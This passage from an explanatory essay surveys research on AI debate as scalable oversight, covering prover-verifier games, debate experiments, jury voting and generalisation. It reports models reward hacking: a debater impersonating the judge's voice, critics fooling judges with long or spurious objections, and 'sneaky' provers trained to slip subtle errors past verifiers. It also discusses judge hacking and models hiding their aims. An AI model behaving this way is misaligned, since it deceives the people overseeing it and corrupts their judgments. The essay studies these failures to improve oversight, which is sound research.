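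Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best guess is right 40% of the time, but the debater can persuade the judge to accept it only 30% of the time. Another word is right 20% of the time, but the debater can persuade the judge to accept it 60% of the time. A debater rewarded for winning will argue for the second word, so its answers will be half as accurate as they could have been. An opponent can defend the best guess, but it will have the same difficulty explaining that guess.

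This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental finding. Recchia and colleagues expect the problem wherever recognising complex patterns works better than explicit reasoning, and think it may become more common as questions get harder. A debater could sometimes avoid the problem by citing its track record. "I have been right about 90% of questions like this one" is a leaf claim that a judge can check without understanding the patterns. But a track record requires many similar questions with known answers, and these don't exist for questions like the long-term effects of a new policy.

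Some debate protocols deliberately reject claims that have no stable decomposition, even true ones, to keep out obfuscated arguments. This can be sensible if accepting a false claim is much worse than missing a true one. But the answers a system learns to give may then be a biased sample of its knowledge.

### The cost of checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

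To prevent this, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In some rounds they gave the prover a "helpful" role and rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In others they gave it a "sneaky" role and rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. They repeatedly retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution.

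With training, the helpful solutions became more accurate and stayed about as easy for people to judge. But they were less accurate than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies as 60% and 80%.

The mistakes in the sneaky solutions also became subtler, and a pilot study with some design flaws suggested that people became worse at spotting them. Similarly, the skilled advocate in the first example gets more false claims past the judge as he practises. The verifier also became harder to fool, so the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier improves faster. The training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It did not produce accurate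 solutions that were also easy to check when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range or as large as the prover.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns to solve the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original method got 22.3%. The models were small and older, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. They also say the original method may have done badly partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

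Models that weren't trained to write checkable reasoning also vary in how useful their reasoning is to other models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer portions of the reasoning written by 12 openly available models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy and second to last for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. So a model can be highly accurate and still write reasoning that a weaker model can follow.

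Kim and Lee's solution works only if the solver's reasoning can be translated into a derivation that people can follow. Every grade-school mathematics problem has a short derivation that a patient adult can follow, even if the solver found the answer in another way. A debater who has to predict the next word may have no such derivation to give, and a translator could then only invent reasons that sound convincing.

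## Which oversight tasks can debate reach?

A debater gains from inventing convincing reasons only if the judge accepts them, and researchers have measured how often judges do. In the early experiments, the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories before judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, where a single adviser has no opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor any help.

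A supervisor may see all of an AI system's work and still not know whether it is right. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation, among others, using mathematics, coding and logic questions with nothing hidden from an AI judge. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when that answer was chosen at random. Results were mixed when debate was compared with letting the judge answer alone.

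### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. In debate, a strong model solves a problem and argues for its answer. The same model then acts as critic, saying whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

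The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in macro-F1 points, on a 100-point scale. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the speakers had said.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
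| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge halved the first gain to 7.3 points, though it remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. The debating models were better at checking answers than at solving problems in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough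 by itself.

Where debate worked, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. The judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic would have scored about as well, so the evidence that these judges checked the critic's claims comes from the transcripts. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, so nobody had to defend a verdict it thought false, and we can't tell much from these results about how the judge would cope with a skilled liar.

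Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after a full debate as after the opening statements in 94% to 99% of cases.

### Training the debaters

These experiments used finished models. If developers train a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. Alice, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether her final answer was right and stayed fixed during training. In the debate condition, the model playing Alice also played Bob, who criticised her solution and earned the share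 of the judge's votes that she did not. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards rose while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent, and was doing so in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

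With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice stopped impersonating it. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but Alice also stayed near her peak instead of declining. That stability matters more in practice because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

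The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time because their length impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably learn to hack the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them. They also describe similar training by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

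Giving Alice an extra turn to answer Bob did not help with the normal judge, but it did help when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Alice's accuracy with the rebuttal then nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals may therefore be useful when the judge is too weak to check the critic. The debates were not very informative, since Bob invented quotations and Alice answered in capital letters.

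Bob also learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore have the advantage that Elasky and colleagues describe and still be unable to use it to convince the judge.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an argument about them, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about each topic.

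The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the reported rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate comes from only one of them. Debate corrected many mistaken people, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

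People who felt sure after reading a debate were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, accuracy after a debate was 61.3% overall but 75% among the roughly one quarter of answers given with at least 85% confidence. A developer could train on only those answers, provided that debaters didn't learn to raise people's confidence without making their answers more accurate.

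AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already. This fits the early experiments with hidden stories. The results are less encouraging for oversight by weak models, because the weakest ones lacked much of the information and still got worse.

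### Can a jury correct a judge's mistakes?

A judge who is right about 99% of leaf claims can still be fooled by a dishonest debater who knows which 1% she gets wrong. He can build a tree whose false claims are all ones she will accept, so it won't matter which of them his opponent challenges. High average accuracy therefore doesn't protect the judge if a debater can find and use her mistakes. Carro and colleagues attribute this worry to Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

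Voting works well if each judge is usually right and their mistakes are independent. If each of seven judges has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 29% of the time, less often than a single judge would be.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These figures come from regrouping answers that people had given individually, and letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

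Panels of AI judges did not gain significantly from voting, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion made judges conform. In three-member panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the judges in mixed panels also had different invented biographies, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

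These debaters all argued for statements chosen in advance. Nobody searched for claims that a particular jury would get wrong, so the results do not measure how a jury would do against an opponent who had studied that jury.

### Finding the actual error

A critic can help an honest judge only by finding the actual error, and a correct verdict doesn't prove that the critic found it. The datasets of Recchia and colleagues can be used to test this directly, because experts marked where each flawed solution fails or explained why. A model reads a solution, decides whether it is flawed, and describes any error. Another model then compares this description with the expert's annotation. The table shows how often the best model tested found the right error.

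| Subject | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (a clinician) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| US law, sentence by sentence | 82% | 59% (an attorney) |
| Mathematics | 87% | 91% (a model shown the correct solution) |
| Science | 69% | 79% (a model shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about computer programs | 77% | 60% (a programmer) |
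| The same, with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% (a programmer) |
| Lojban, an invented language with exact grammar rules | 87% | 87% (an expert speaker) |

The strongest models in the test, o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from spring 2025, and later models probably find more errors. The human figure of 34% for medicine partly reflects disagreement among doctors. The two clinicians who reviewed each question chose the same answer only 61% of the time, according to the 2025 version by Recchia and colleagues.

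On the science questions, GPT-4o and o3-mini were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but GPT-4o described the right error in 41% of the flawed solutions and o3-mini in 62%. A training method that rewarded only the verdict would give both models about the same reward.

Both models and people did worst on arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. A claim tree needs sound intermediate steps, so a checker who relaxes once the conclusion looks right will miss the faults that matter.

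Mathematics and Lojban are at the top of the table and science is lower, but the difference may come entirely from how well people hid the flaws rather than how well each subject breaks down. Experts edited many of the science solutions to deceive non-experts, while GPT-4 drafted the mathematical errors and the researchers revised them to make sure they were properly constructed and accurately described.

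### Debates without trees

Almost none of these debates used a claim tree. The debaters wrote free text, and the judge read all of it and decided. The debates about stories came closest, because a quotation is a leaf claim that a judge can check. No protocol required debaters to state a combining rule or led the judge down to a single step.

In the training experiment, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even if Bob shows that her fourth step is wrong, her answer may still be right by luck, so the judge has to solve the problem himself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage. They also had Alice write in short numbered steps without an opponent, and her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format distracted her from the mathematics. This result suggests that forcing a model to write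 in steps can hurt its accuracy, but it doesn't test debates in which the judge checks only one step.

The only training result also comes from mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. The experiments therefore show that a critic can help a judge under certain conditions, but not yet that one helps more when the argument breaks down well. To test this, researchers could have the same judges assess both free-form debates and debates that descend a tree, using some questions with stable decompositions and some without. If the theory is right about trees, descending one should help mainly on the questions with stable decompositions.

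### Six oversight tasks

Until somebody runs that experiment, the five tests are the best available guide to where debate is likely to work. In the table, "tolerates errors" means the conclusion can still hold even if a few sub-claims are false.

| Task | Checkable leaves | Local steps | Agreed rule | Tolerates errors | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
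| Reviewing code against a specification | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, if the machine behaves as assumed |
| Auditing a research report | Partly | Partly | No | Sometimes | No |
| Predicting a plan's consequences | Few | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Explaining why a model acted as it did | Partly | Partly | No | Sometimes | No |
| Trading off values | Facts only | Partly | No | Sometimes | No |

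Debaters could usefully argue about whether the formal statement in a formal proof means what the author claims. In a prose proof, a critic who finds a gap can name the step, and a judge with enough training can examine it, but debate won't reveal a gap that nobody can find.

Code suits a critic particularly well because a single failing input refutes the claim that a program is correct for every input. One of the programs collected by Recchia and colleagues is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skips a mountain if it is as tall as the one before. A defender of the program notices this and calls it harmless. A critic can reply with a list in which two mountains are 900 metres high. The program prints only two heights for this list, and a judge who can't read code can count them. This works only if the critic can find a failing input. If a malicious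 author has made the program fail only on a single password that nobody will guess, the judge needs a proof.

When a debate is about a research report, an opponent can rerun the analysis, look in the agent's records for comparisons it left out, and show that another reasonable choice in the analysis reverses the result. The judge can check each objection if the records are complete, but she still has to decide which ones are serious. A word limit would force the opponent to choose among them, but he might choose badly. Bob learned to quibble about the wording of mathematics problems, such as whether a number had to be real, because this occasionally earned him part of the reward.

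Suppose an AI system advises a town to replace its buses with minibuses people order by phone. The debaters can check the costs and what happened in similar towns, and they can point out consequences the plan leaves out. But no document shows how many drivers would leave their cars at home. The town could try the minibuses in one district first and measure part of what it would otherwise have to forecast. A trial like this works for plans that people can test cheaply and reverse, but not for a decision that has to be right the first time.

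Debaters can sometimes explain why a model acted as it did by changing one thing and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Kenton and colleagues told Bob either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, or to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he was equally adversarial with both instructions, so the instruction doesn't explain his behaviour, and the reward probably does. A judge can follow this reasoning without knowing how the model works internally.

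Tests that remove one possible reason for a model's action are harder to interpret when the model has two sufficient reasons, because removing either one alone doesn't change the action. People also disagree about what evidence would show that a model intended to deceive, and the list of possible causes has no obvious end. Kenton and colleagues had complete control over their experiment but still lack a detailed explanation of why debate kept the judge reliable.

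The minibuses also raise a question of values. They might save money and shorten most journeys, but leave some elderly people without transport because they can't use the booking system. Debaters can establish how many people that is, but not how much time saved by others would make up for it. Experiments on subjective questions can show only whether judges are consistent. Kenton and colleagues expect that without an objective answer, judges will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. The town's residents or their council would have to decide, and a debate could at most make sure they knew the facts.

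### Research without experiments or proofs

AI companies hope to use AI systems for alignment research, the study of how to make such systems do what people intend. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates the empirical part of this research from the conceptual part. An experiment on whether a training method reduces reward hacking is empirical, and other scientists can assess it by the usual methods. An argument that some future system would hide its aims during training is largely conceptual, because nobody can yet run a decisive experiment and the argument is too informal to prove.

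Assessors then have to decide whether the argument seems right, and experts in the field still disagree about many arguments of this kind. By the five tests, this work is more like philosophy than mathematics. A debate could expose a contradiction or an overlooked possibility, but a judge who shares the field's blind spots would reward arguments that fit them.

Carlsmith nevertheless suggests that AI systems could do the empirical work first, since its results might give people better tools for assessing the conceptual work. Researchers could test, for example, which methods help judges with hard conceptual questions in fields where the answers later became known. This approach depends on how much of the conceptual work can wait for those results.

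### Relying on generalisation

Where no usable tree of claims exists, developers could train a model to answer honestly on tasks that people can check and rely on it to stay honest on the others. Barnes and Christiano's distinction between reasoning and generalising from data suggests this approach. The judge would then need evidence that the training carries over to those other tasks.

Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 typically performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged it to keep its confident answers even when they conflicted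 with the labels. The same approach was much less effective at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

These experiments move from easy questions to hard ones of a similar kind. Moving from proofs and programs to the effects of a new policy is a much larger step. If the checks never fail, a model that says what it believes behaves identically to one that says what a checker would accept. The two models behave differently only on tasks where the checks are missing or mistaken, and those are the tasks where the developer needs to know which model she has.

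She could partly test this by holding back questions that look uncheckable to the model but whose answers she knows, such as a forecast about events after its training data end. Honest answers to these would be evidence that its other forecasts are honest too. They would be weaker evidence about questions that nobody will ever be able to settle, particularly if the model can recognise such questions.

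Tricks for impressing the judge can also carry over to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without an opponent, her rewards rose on problems she had never seen while her accuracy on them fell. A developer who plans to rely on generalisation therefore needs a judge that is hard to fool on the checkable tasks, and debate may be most useful for providing one.
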